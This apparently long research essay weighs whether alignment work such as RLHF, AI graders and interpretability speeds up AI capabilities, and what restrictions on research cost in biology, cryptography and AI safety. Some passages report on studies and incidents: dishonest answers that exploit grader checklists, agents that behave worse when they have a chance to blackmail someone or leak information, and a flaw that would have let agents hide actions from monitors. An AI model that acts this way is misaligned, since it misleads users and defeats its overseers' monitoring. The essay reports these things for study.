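Human judgements are slow and expensive, so Anthropic's constitutional AI used a model for much of the judging. This was a step towards scalable oversight, but it also helped commercially, since a model can grade far more answers than people can.

AE Studio, a company that funds and conducts alignment research, argued in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025) that alignment methods often make models more capable as well as safer. In one of the ten examples it described, researchers told a model whether each step of its reasoning was right, instead of grading only the final answer, and the model became better at difficult mathematics. In another, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions rather than copy right ones. With about 50,000 examples, these models matched others trained on 140 times as much data.

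AE Studio was trying to persuade American policymakers that alignment is good for business, and its list of examples is generous about what counts as alignment research. It includes a method in which a model generates, recombines and refines answers to planning problems, which a capability team could have published without mentioning safety. The examples are good evidence that alignment and capability research share techniques, but weak evidence that safety researchers found them first. One reader observed that researchers could invent the same technique for either purpose and then use it for the other.

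OpenAI's "prover-verifier games" came more clearly from oversight research. One model, the prover, writes solutions to elementary school mathematics problems, and another, the verifier, learns to recognise the correct ones even when the prover's solutions are meant to fool it. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that training a model only to be correct produced accurate solutions that were hard to follow. People made nearly twice as many mistakes checking those solutions as checking solutions from the new method.

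A year later, OpenAI was using a "universal verifier" in reinforcement learning, according to a report in The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. The verifier rated answers automatically, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing, and OpenAI reportedly used it to train the model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If it came from the prover-verifier games, it would be a striking example of alignment research advancing capabilities. The names are similar, but OpenAI has not published anything that connects the two.

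Other researchers have been more open about how AI graders work. A program can check whether an answer to a sum is right, but not whether a medical explanation is good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write a checklist for each question, guided by a reference answer. Each item has a weight and belongs to one of four categories: essential facts, important reasoning, optional detail and common mistakes. The checklist score then becomes the reward.

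Later work improved each part of this system. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that more detailed and discriminating checklists gave two small models a stronger reward signal during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first trains the grader with reinforcement learning. Several frontier models score each sample answer, and the grader learns to match their median score on each item. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents that write research reports, and its judge scores each item from 0 to 4.

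These systems descend from RLHF in that a learned judge supplies the reward. It is harder to say how much of them to count as spillover from alignment research, because by 2025 developers were running short of ways to reward a model on tasks that a program could not check. They therefore had a strong commercial reason to invent AI graders even if no safety researcher had done so. Constitutional AI may have given developers a large head start in 2022 but only a small one by 2025.

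Capability researchers have also worked on one of the main problems in oversight. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested AI-written checklists on requests that no honest answer could fully satisfy, for instance because the evidence did not support the conclusion the user wanted. The right response was to admit this. For eleven models that wrote checklists, an attacker found a dishonest answer that exploited the checklist in 8 to 26 per cent of cases. A solution would help both safety researchers who want honest models and any company that trains models with such checklists.

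### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The standard example in interpretability is Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model design from December 2022. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes it as the first real-world case its author knew of in which interpretability had contributed to a capability advance.

H3 was an attempt to process long texts with less computation. A transformer uses attention to compare each word with every earlier word, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. A state-space model processes the words in order and carries forward a compressed summary. Its computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text, but the summary may lose a detail that matters later.

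Anthropic's researchers discovered parts of transformers, called induction heads, that retrieve details from earlier in a text. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Calloway" and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Calloway" more likely to come next.

"Hungry Hungry Hippos", the paper that introduced H3, used Anthropic's account of induction heads to work out what state-space models lacked. In a test called associative recall, a model reads pairs such as A4, B7 and C2, then is given B and has to answer 7. The paper sketched how a transformer with two layers of attention could solve the test, and H3 was then designed to remember earlier items and compare them with the current one. The paper on Hyena, a later model based on H3, also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiring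 the work.

The influence is therefore well documented, but how much time it saved is not. Engineers comparing the two kinds of model would probably have noticed anyway that state-space models were bad at retrieving details, though the research on induction heads helped explain what to build. The case study's author did not expect H3 or Hyena to shorten AI timelines much, or similar designs to become the state of the art. Lawrence Chan, whose essay with Hobbhahn was partly a response to the alarm over H3, replied that researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models.

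State-space models have done better since then. Mamba reused part of the design of H3, which came out a year earlier, and companies including AI21 Labs and Nvidia have built language models that combine Mamba with attention. These models were not the most capable of their time. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those models use state-space layers. Even if they do, research on induction heads would deserve only a small part of the credit, because Mamba's designers added important ideas.

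### How much interpretability has contributed

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025) gives H3 as one of several examples of analysis leading to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a classifier was responding to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones. Researchers studying vision transformers learned that adding spare tokens, called registers, improved the models. Others found that models give a surprising amount of attention to a few unimportant words, which led to further improvements. Potts also cites better ways of representing each word's position in a text, which helped make possible the very long inputs that current transformers accept.

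One participant in an online debate, however, said that transparency research had contributed almost nothing to capabilities, and challenged critics of interpretability to name a single substantial advance that the field had decisively influenced.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal studies of how models behave, many of them by people trying to improve the models. On that definition, the claim that there has been almost no spillover is clearly wrong. Potts credits careful analysis for better position encodings, which Chan himself listed among the few design changes that had survived as models grew. But an advance made by researchers who were trying to improve capabilities is not a spillover from safety research. Of Potts's examples, only induction heads clearly came from a group that studied models for safety reasons.

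Potts also had a reason to emphasise success, since he was defending his field to people who thought it useless. On safety, however, he said he still had no success story to offer. He noted that when OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people discovered the problem by watching how it behaved. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internal computations to find or fix the problem.

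Premise 4 of the spillover argument compares alignment research's effect on capabilities with its effect on alignment. One reader of the case study granted that interpretability had done little for capabilities but said it had done just as little for alignment, and that many more papers had used it for capabilities. The reader advised researchers to study a model's values, where a discovery would be less useful to capability teams than a general account of how transformers work.

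Another reader doubted that counting papers was enough to answer the question. One more way to make a model more capable adds little if there are many, whereas a single good way to align a model could be very valuable if there are very few.

Since those exchanges, Goodfire has used interpretability to reduce a small model's hallucinations and has begun offering its training methods to customers. Nobody has shown a similar gain in a frontier model. But improving models is Goodfire's business, whereas H3 only happened to draw on an idea from interpretability research.

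### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Stories about particular discoveries are biased towards the ones that people noticed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined more systematically whether tests of safety really measure something else. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an increase in capability as progress on safety.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most. This sum, which served as each model's capability score, accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the models.

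They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. For *n* models with no ties, this is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the top two models swap places, the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. A correlation of zero means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

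| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
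| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks generated by software | −28.4% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied were closely correlated with capability. They were especially critical of scalable oversight, arguing that many of the methods given that name were general capability improvements. Researchers had increasingly used the term for step-by-step feedback that made models better at mathematics.

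The choice of measure made a large difference. The Brier score, another common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with general capabilities, because it also rewards a model for being right more often. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a larger model.

These correlations show that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests. They don't measure spillover, which is the effect of safety research on capability. If a new technique added ten points to every model's TruthfulQA score, the models would keep the same order and the correlation would stay at 81.2 per cent. It would also stay there if the technique made every model equally more capable, so the correlation could be the same whether there was no spillover or a great deal.

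Another weakness in the criticism of oversight is that models' own scores do not show how well the judge does, which is what an oversight experiment measures. GPQA uses difficult science questions with known answers so that researchers can check whether a person with AI help reached the right one, but a capable model will also do well on such questions without a person.

A better test of spillover would apply a safety technique to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues considered a rule that researchers should hold the model constant, but thought people would ignore it once a benchmark became popular. As an example, they cited image recognition, where researchers had proposed robustness measures that accounted for general accuracy, but later work drifted away from them. Even a before-and-after test would miss cases like H3, in which an idea moved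 to a different kind of model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, running four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when the researchers counted correct judgements of both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. The correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85 with just nine models, so correlations from a few dozen models, including those in *Safetywashing*, may change considerably as researchers add more models.

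Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to behave worse in fictional situations that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.239 between general skill and safe choices among eight agents that operate a phone. Two of the agents each completed about 53 per cent of ordinary tasks, but one chose safely 88 per cent of the time and the other 31 per cent.

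*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to individual lives. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same developer, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. These results suggest that safety does not automatically improve with capability, so research on safe behaviour at least has a different aim from research on capability. They do not show whether research on safe behaviour also makes models more capable.

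### Adversarial training

*Safetywashing* provides some evidence on adversarial training because it includes several tests of robustness. One tests vision models on images whose pixels a program has changed slightly to cause mistakes. Among 63 adversarially trained models, resistance to these attacks had a correlation of −41.8 per cent with accuracy on ordinary images. The more robust models tended to be less accurate, which suggests that making models robust reduces their accuracy rather than advancing their capabilities.

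Another vision test uses unaltered photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Scores on this test had a 97.9 per cent correlation with capability, so robustness in this sense is almost the same as accuracy. A technique that taught a car to recognise pedestrians in fog would make it both safer and more capable. Scores on language tests that disturb the text with typing errors or changed words also correlated positively with capability.

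Safety scores on jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capabilities, between −28 and −43 per cent, but the reason may have little to do with training. A weak model can seem safe because it cannot carry out a harmful request. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an agent gets a better safety score the less of a harmful task it completes. The small Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 models on that test, although it was among the worst at science questions.

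Comparisons between models also cannot show how adversarial training affects any one model. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who cite several methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable overall. That is a reason to think direct spillover into capabilities has been small, at least for training against deliberate attacks.

The indirect effect could be larger. A company may release a model sooner, or sell it to cautious customers, once it resists jailbreaks. The revenue can pay for the next model, as Guest and colleagues warned. But any company worried about embarrassing headlines has its own reason to fix jailbreaks, so safety researchers may have sped up that work only slightly. Nobody has estimated this effect as Christiano did for RLHF.

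### Which area has had the most spillover

Scalable oversight has had the most demonstrated spillover into capabilities, if it includes RLHF. Alignment researchers developed RLHF, it made language models far more useful, and nearly every leading developer adopted it. This ranking is fairly certain, but how much RLHF sped up AI is much less certain, because the estimates of days or weeks depend on guesses about investment and about what others would have done. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes spillover in an economic model, but simply assumes a value of 0.2 for how strongly extra safety computing speeds up capabilities. Any calculation of whether a restriction is worthwhile has to make a similar assumption. RLHF may also be a poor guide to newer oversight research, because capability teams now work on AI graders for their own reasons.

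Interpretability ranks second, with moderate confidence. H3 shows that its findings can help capability researchers, but no one has traced a major advance in frontier models to interpretability research done for safety. That ranking could change quickly if methods like Goodfire's prove effective on larger models. Soares's argument was about what would happen once the field succeeded, so a small spillover so far doesn't contradict it.

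Adversarial training seems to have advanced capabilities the least of the three, but its ranking is the least certain. Training against deliberate attacks seems to leave general capability unchanged or slightly lower it, though the evidence is mostly correlations between models. Counting the commercial value of resisting jailbreaks could also rank it above interpretability.

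## What restrictions on research have cost in biology and cryptography

The cost of restricting alignment research depends on how much useful work the restriction stops, while the benefit depends partly on how much spillover it prevents. Researchers have tried to measure the loss of useful work in biology. The best studies, on stem cells and dangerous pathogens, compare a restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. The evidence on export controls on cryptography and pauses in risky virus research consists only of records of what stopped and what went wrong.

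### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep renewing themselves), but not to create or study new ones. Few of the existing lines were useful for treating patients, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. Private and state funders could still pay for work on new lines, but researchers who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for it. No federal grants had gone to embryonic stem cell research before, so the policy was a restriction mainly compared with what scientists had expected under the previous administration.

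Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from citations. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers from the United States and from other countries cited them each year. To check whether American research was losing ground in every field, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but the policy restricted only stem cell research.

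Suppose that in both fields American laboratories at first produced 100 follow-up papers for every 100 from abroad. If the American figure later fell to 90 in RNA interference and 45 in stem cells, American stem cell output would be half the expected level. Using this kind of comparison, Furman and colleagues found that American output was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a gap.

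Yearly output recovered but did not make up for the earlier shortfalls. If expected output had been the same every year, those shortfalls would add up to nearly three years of American research.

The recovery was also uneven. Output at the 25 leading American universities averaged about 33 per cent below the expected level and then recovered almost completely, while output at other American institutions averaged 46 per cent below and recovered only partly. Leading universities could attract private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Other American researchers worked with foreign laboratories, and the output of these international teams fell significantly only in 2001.

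The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy had increased funding for stem cells by prompting states, companies and charities to pay for the work. If so, much of the money came too late to prevent the early decline. New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so only in December 2005.

The study's main weakness is that a policy announced in August 2001 cannot explain much of that year's fall, because research takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the 2001 fall to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, but that uncertainty also had little time to affect papers published in early 2001. Something else may already have been holding back American stem cell research.

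A second comparison raises the same doubt. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, they found a significant American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because scientists could easily switch between the two kinds of stem cell research. But if Americans had switched to adult and animal cells, the gap should have been wider. The narrower gap suggests either that the policy also harmed research on adult and animal cells, or that American stem cell research was falling behind for other reasons and the main estimate is too high.

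### Anthrax and Ebola

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American addresses and killed five people. Congress responded with two laws on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as dangerous. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people, including convicted criminals and citizens of some countries, from possessing them. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 made laboratories register the agents they held and required security checks on staff who handled them.

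*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as the comparison group. The restricted fields grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and collaboration between organisations. The researchers had expected a few large institutions to dominate, but this did not happen.

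The number of papers per dollar fell. The figures in the middle columns below come from Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Pathogen | Covered by the laws | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
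| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as roughly a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, even though *Klebsiella* research faced no new rules. After adjusting for that, costs rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports that the team could not match funding to particular papers. Morse, who worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of animals and animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Funding also rose after the attacks. When a government quickly expands a field's budget, some of the money goes to new laboratories and projects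 that have not yet produced papers, so the cost per paper can rise even without restrictions.

Surveys provide more direct evidence that the rules took time and money from research. In 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades, and over 20 per cent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Some prominent scientists publicly left the field. Dias and colleagues found that newcomers entered the field but many did not stay, although Morse suggests some of those who left may have been students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 per cent of investigators thought the government should regulate these pathogens.

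It is harder to tell what the rules achieved. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but no comparable record exists from before the laws. Many listed pathogens also occur in nature, where someone with microbiological training could collect them. The spores used in the 2001 attacks presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the danger included people who already had permission to work with them.

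For years the government applied the same controls to every listed pathogen, which made research on the less dangerous ones unnecessarily difficult. After a presidential order in 2010, officials chose 13 agents for the strictest security.

### Pauses in gain-of-function research

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Supporters hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape and start a pandemic. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts how two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

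In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged in its announcement, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), that such studies help governments prepare for pandemics. According to the announcement, studies already under way on government contracts had to stop, while researchers with grants were asked to pause voluntarily.

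The pause at first affected work that few people considered dangerous. KBIA (2014), an American radio station, reported on a meeting of government biosecurity advisers five days after the announcement. A researcher named Subbarao told them the pause would stop the search for a small animal in which to study MERS, while an outbreak of the disease was under way. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said the stop-work order she received covered projects that monitored flu viruses already in circulation. Minutes from the advisory board (NSABB, 2014) show that by November officials had sent clarifying letters to everyone who had received such an order.

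Officials then expected the pause to affect about 18 projects. When the government lifted it in December 2017, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), put the number at 21. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the NIH had funded 10 of them during the pause through case-by-case exemptions. The rules, set out in NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, allowed exemptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five MERS, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a mailing-list copy of a *New York Times* report.

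If the other 11 projects stopped for the full 38 months, the pause prevented about 35 project-years of research, plus whatever the exempted projects would have done while they waited. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes Collins as calling those 11 studies "probably obsolete". He could have meant that other researchers had answered the questions, or that the questions no longer mattered.

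Nobody compared this field with an unrestricted one, so the closest available measure of the loss is the number of projects stopped. That number leaves out proposals that researchers never submitted, and it doesn't measure the value of the lost work, on which experts disagreed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said such experiments had "done almost nothing" to improve preparedness for pandemics. If he was right, little was lost by stopping the 11 projects. Collins, however, thought the research was important for developing countermeasures.

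From 2017, senior health officials reviewed proposals before the government funded them. A presidential order in May 2025 reversed this approach by suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. The suspension covered any infectious agent or toxin, rather than just three kinds of virus. The order also ended funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It told agencies to add a term to their grants under which institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for biological research for up to five years.

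### Recombinant DNA

An earlier pause was shorter and applied to fewer experiments. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have.

In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the likely danger. The least risky experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones required sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were to keep postponing the most dangerous. The NIH issued guidelines based on these principles in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

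No study has measured the losses from the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, but the pause lasted only about seven months for most of the work and did not restrict the rest of molecular biology. It also came before many companies had money at stake. Soviet scientists continued these experiments during the pause, while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme, so the pause did not restrain the people with the most dangerous intentions.

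### Cryptography

Export controls on cryptography restricted research and products that civilians used mainly to protect information. From the 1950s the United States treated encryption as a munition. By the 1990s companies needed encryption for online shopping and banking, but they generally had to weaken it in the versions they sold abroad.

Exported software often used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. At a million keys a second, trying every 40-bit key takes about 13 days, and trying every 56-bit key takes almost 2,300 years. In 1995 a French researcher needed eight days to break the encryption on a message from the exported version of the Netscape browser.

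The controls also affected teaching and publication. The US government told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program internationally. In 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the constitution. The government relaxed the controls that year and removed most of those on ordinary commercial software in 2000.

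The weaknesses outlasted the rules because many websites and browsers kept supporting the old export-grade keys to stay compatible with older software. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced modern programs to use those keys. The attacks also put Americans at risk, although the rules were meant to let them keep strong encryption.

Nobody has reliably totaled these costs, and there is no comparison group. The benefit of the restrictions is even harder to measure, because intelligence agencies do not disclose which messages weak encryption let them read.

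Cryptography also provides a rare case where the delay caused by keeping a discovery secret is known. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a method that lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, so secrecy delayed public use of the idea by about four years.

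### What applies to alignment research

The uneven recovery in stem cell research probably has a parallel in AI. A restriction on access to models or computing power would most harm researchers without money or connections, such as students and small university groups, while safety teams inside large companies could often continue. But private money may help less than it did in biology. Donors could pay for a new stem cell laboratory, but they cannot buy access to a frontier model's activations if its developer refuses. Researchers would then have to use models with public weights, which may behave differently.

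The growth in anthrax research shows that a restricted field can expand if a government also gives it more money. More funding could likewise help alignment researchers pay for reviews and secure facilities, but it would not help with a technique that nobody was allowed to test.

The precedents are less useful in other respects. Many opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected to the destruction of embryos, not to any danger from the results. The study of the 2001 policy can therefore show how scientists respond to a funding limit, but not whether a limit makes anyone safer. The pathogen study likewise measures losses to research but not how much the laws delayed an attacker. Both figures are needed to work out how a restriction changes the margin between safety methods and dangerous systems.

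MERS research and cryptography are closer to alignment research, because the restricted work in both fields could itself protect people. Experiments that train small models against monitors might show which monitors developers can still trust. An exemption for these experiments would resemble the exemptions for MERS projects. It would need to be ready before the restriction began to avoid a similar interruption to research.

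Results also spread faster in AI, so keeping methods secret is likely to fail sooner than controlling pathogens. Laboratories have to obtain, store and handle pathogens safely, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. A training method can be a few pages of text or code, much like the encryption programs that opponents of the cryptography controls printed in books and on T-shirts, and anyone can now copy a published method around the world in seconds.

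The dangerous part is also harder to identify in alignment research. When Morse wrote, the select agent list had 65 entries, and a laboratory could usually tell whether it held one of them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, points out a gap even in this list, whose rules on synthetic viral DNA cover whole genomes but not shorter sequences that may also be dangerous. Nobody could have known to include induction heads in a comparable list of alignment findings before someone used them to design H3. Regulators would have to predict how people might use an idea, and the stop-work orders of 2014 show that officials can misjudge the scope of a restriction even when it names only three kinds of virus.

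Rules that get stricter as experiments get riskier, like those from Asilomar, would limit this problem if experts could agree on which experiments were riskiest. Biologists could start from what they knew about how organisms survive and cause disease, but alignment researchers have no similar basis for judging whether a result on a small model will help someone build a dangerous one.

Lost time may also matter more in AI. American stem cell research took about six years to return to its expected level, and scientists could then continue their work. Alignment researchers would not have that chance if developers built a dangerous system during a similar delay.

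## What secrecy, closed models and pauses have cost AI safety work

The evidence from AI is weaker than the evidence from biology. It consists mostly of researchers' recollections of secrecy at MIRI, a survey of which models interpretability papers studied, and figures that AI companies released about their own pauses in 2026. None of it includes a comparison as good as the one between stem cells and RNA interference, so it shows that restrictions affected safety work more reliably than it shows by how much.

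### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced new research directions aimed at "deconfusion", which roughly means clearing up basic confusions about how advanced AI would work. It also explained why MIRI would share less of its research and invited software engineers to join. Researchers elsewhere normally publish by default, but MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

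The secrecy extended to private conversations with other alignment researchers. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes someone who had worked under the policy and later thought that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). In this person's account, MIRI was protecting a way of thinking more than any particular result. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky supposedly had a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities, and if they talked freely to other alignment researchers, it might spread to OpenAI and speed up its capability research. The person thought MIRI had too little evidence for this and should have shared more.

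The feared harm could occur only if other researchers picked up the mindset, it reached OpenAI, and it made a difference there. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of harm would be one in eight, while other alignment researchers were certain to go without MIRI's ideas. The precaution could still have been right if the harm was large enough or the ideas were of little use to anyone else.

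Secrecy does not seem to have stopped MIRI from hiring, at least at first. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that it had three more research staff than at its 2017 fundraiser and expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But these numbers are small, and they leave out people who never applied because they wanted to publish.

Testimony cannot establish what the field lost through MIRI's secrecy. A former insider knows the ideas but can only guess what outsiders would have done with them, and outsiders cannot judge the ideas at all, as one reader of *I Would Have Solved Alignment* admitted. The reader also questioned whether the withheld work was alignment research. MIRI's silence would have looked the same from outside whether its ideas were brilliant or mistaken. The field lost a great deal if they were brilliant, but if they were mistaken, the main loss was the criticism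 that might have helped MIRI find its mistakes sooner.

Supporters of the policy have a similar difficulty, because the best way to show that a withheld idea was dangerous would be to describe it, which they want to avoid. Historians could measure the delay caused by GCHQ's secrecy only because the agency eventually released its records. Estimating any delay caused by MIRI's secrecy would require its unpublished results and their dates.

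MIRI later turned from technical research towards policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change because they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time at the current rate of AI progress. The change may have increased the harm from secrecy, because when an institute stops working on unpublished ideas, nobody else can continue the work unless it releases them.

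Deciding case by case whether to withhold ideas also has drawbacks. The reader who could not judge MIRI's secrets withholds some ideas too, and described the decisions as "super annoying and stressful", with no way of ever knowing whether they were right. This reader still preferred deciding case by case to a blanket policy. The testimony is good evidence that secrecy kept alignment researchers from talking to one another, but very weak evidence of how much progress that prevented.

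### The models that outsiders can study

The most capable models usually have private weights, so interpretability researchers outside the companies that built them have to study other models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and compared the largest model with public weights that each one studied by its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent. Few papers studied models that scored 70 per cent or more.

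Closed models cannot explain most of this gap, because much better public models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also blamed the cost and difficulty of running large models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory. The best chips in most well-equipped laboratories held 80 gigabytes each, so researchers would need at least 14 just to load the model, and would then have to adapt their experiment to a model spread across several machines. A model with 70 billion weights would fit on two chips.

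If every company had published its weights in 2024, many of these researchers would probably still have studied small models, because few groups could run larger ones and small models can be a sensible choice when they are cheaper and easier to analyze. Closed weights mattered most to the few groups that could run larger models, since the best public models were less capable than the best private ones. The survey is therefore good evidence that interpretability research lagged behind the frontier, but it only weakly supports the claim that closed models were the reason. It also does not show how often findings from small models failed to apply to larger ones.

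By 2026, some outside groups could test closed models before release, but with limited access. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that government institutes and other outside testers could not verify whether a model was safe to release, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

Giving outsiders more access can reveal faults that a company has missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Anthropic's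 *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* likewise credits American and British government testers with materially improving the company's security. These discoveries are the best evidence that keeping outsiders away harms safety. As with spillover, the size of the harm depends on how soon someone inside the company would have found the same flaws.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see material such as training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

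| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
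| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

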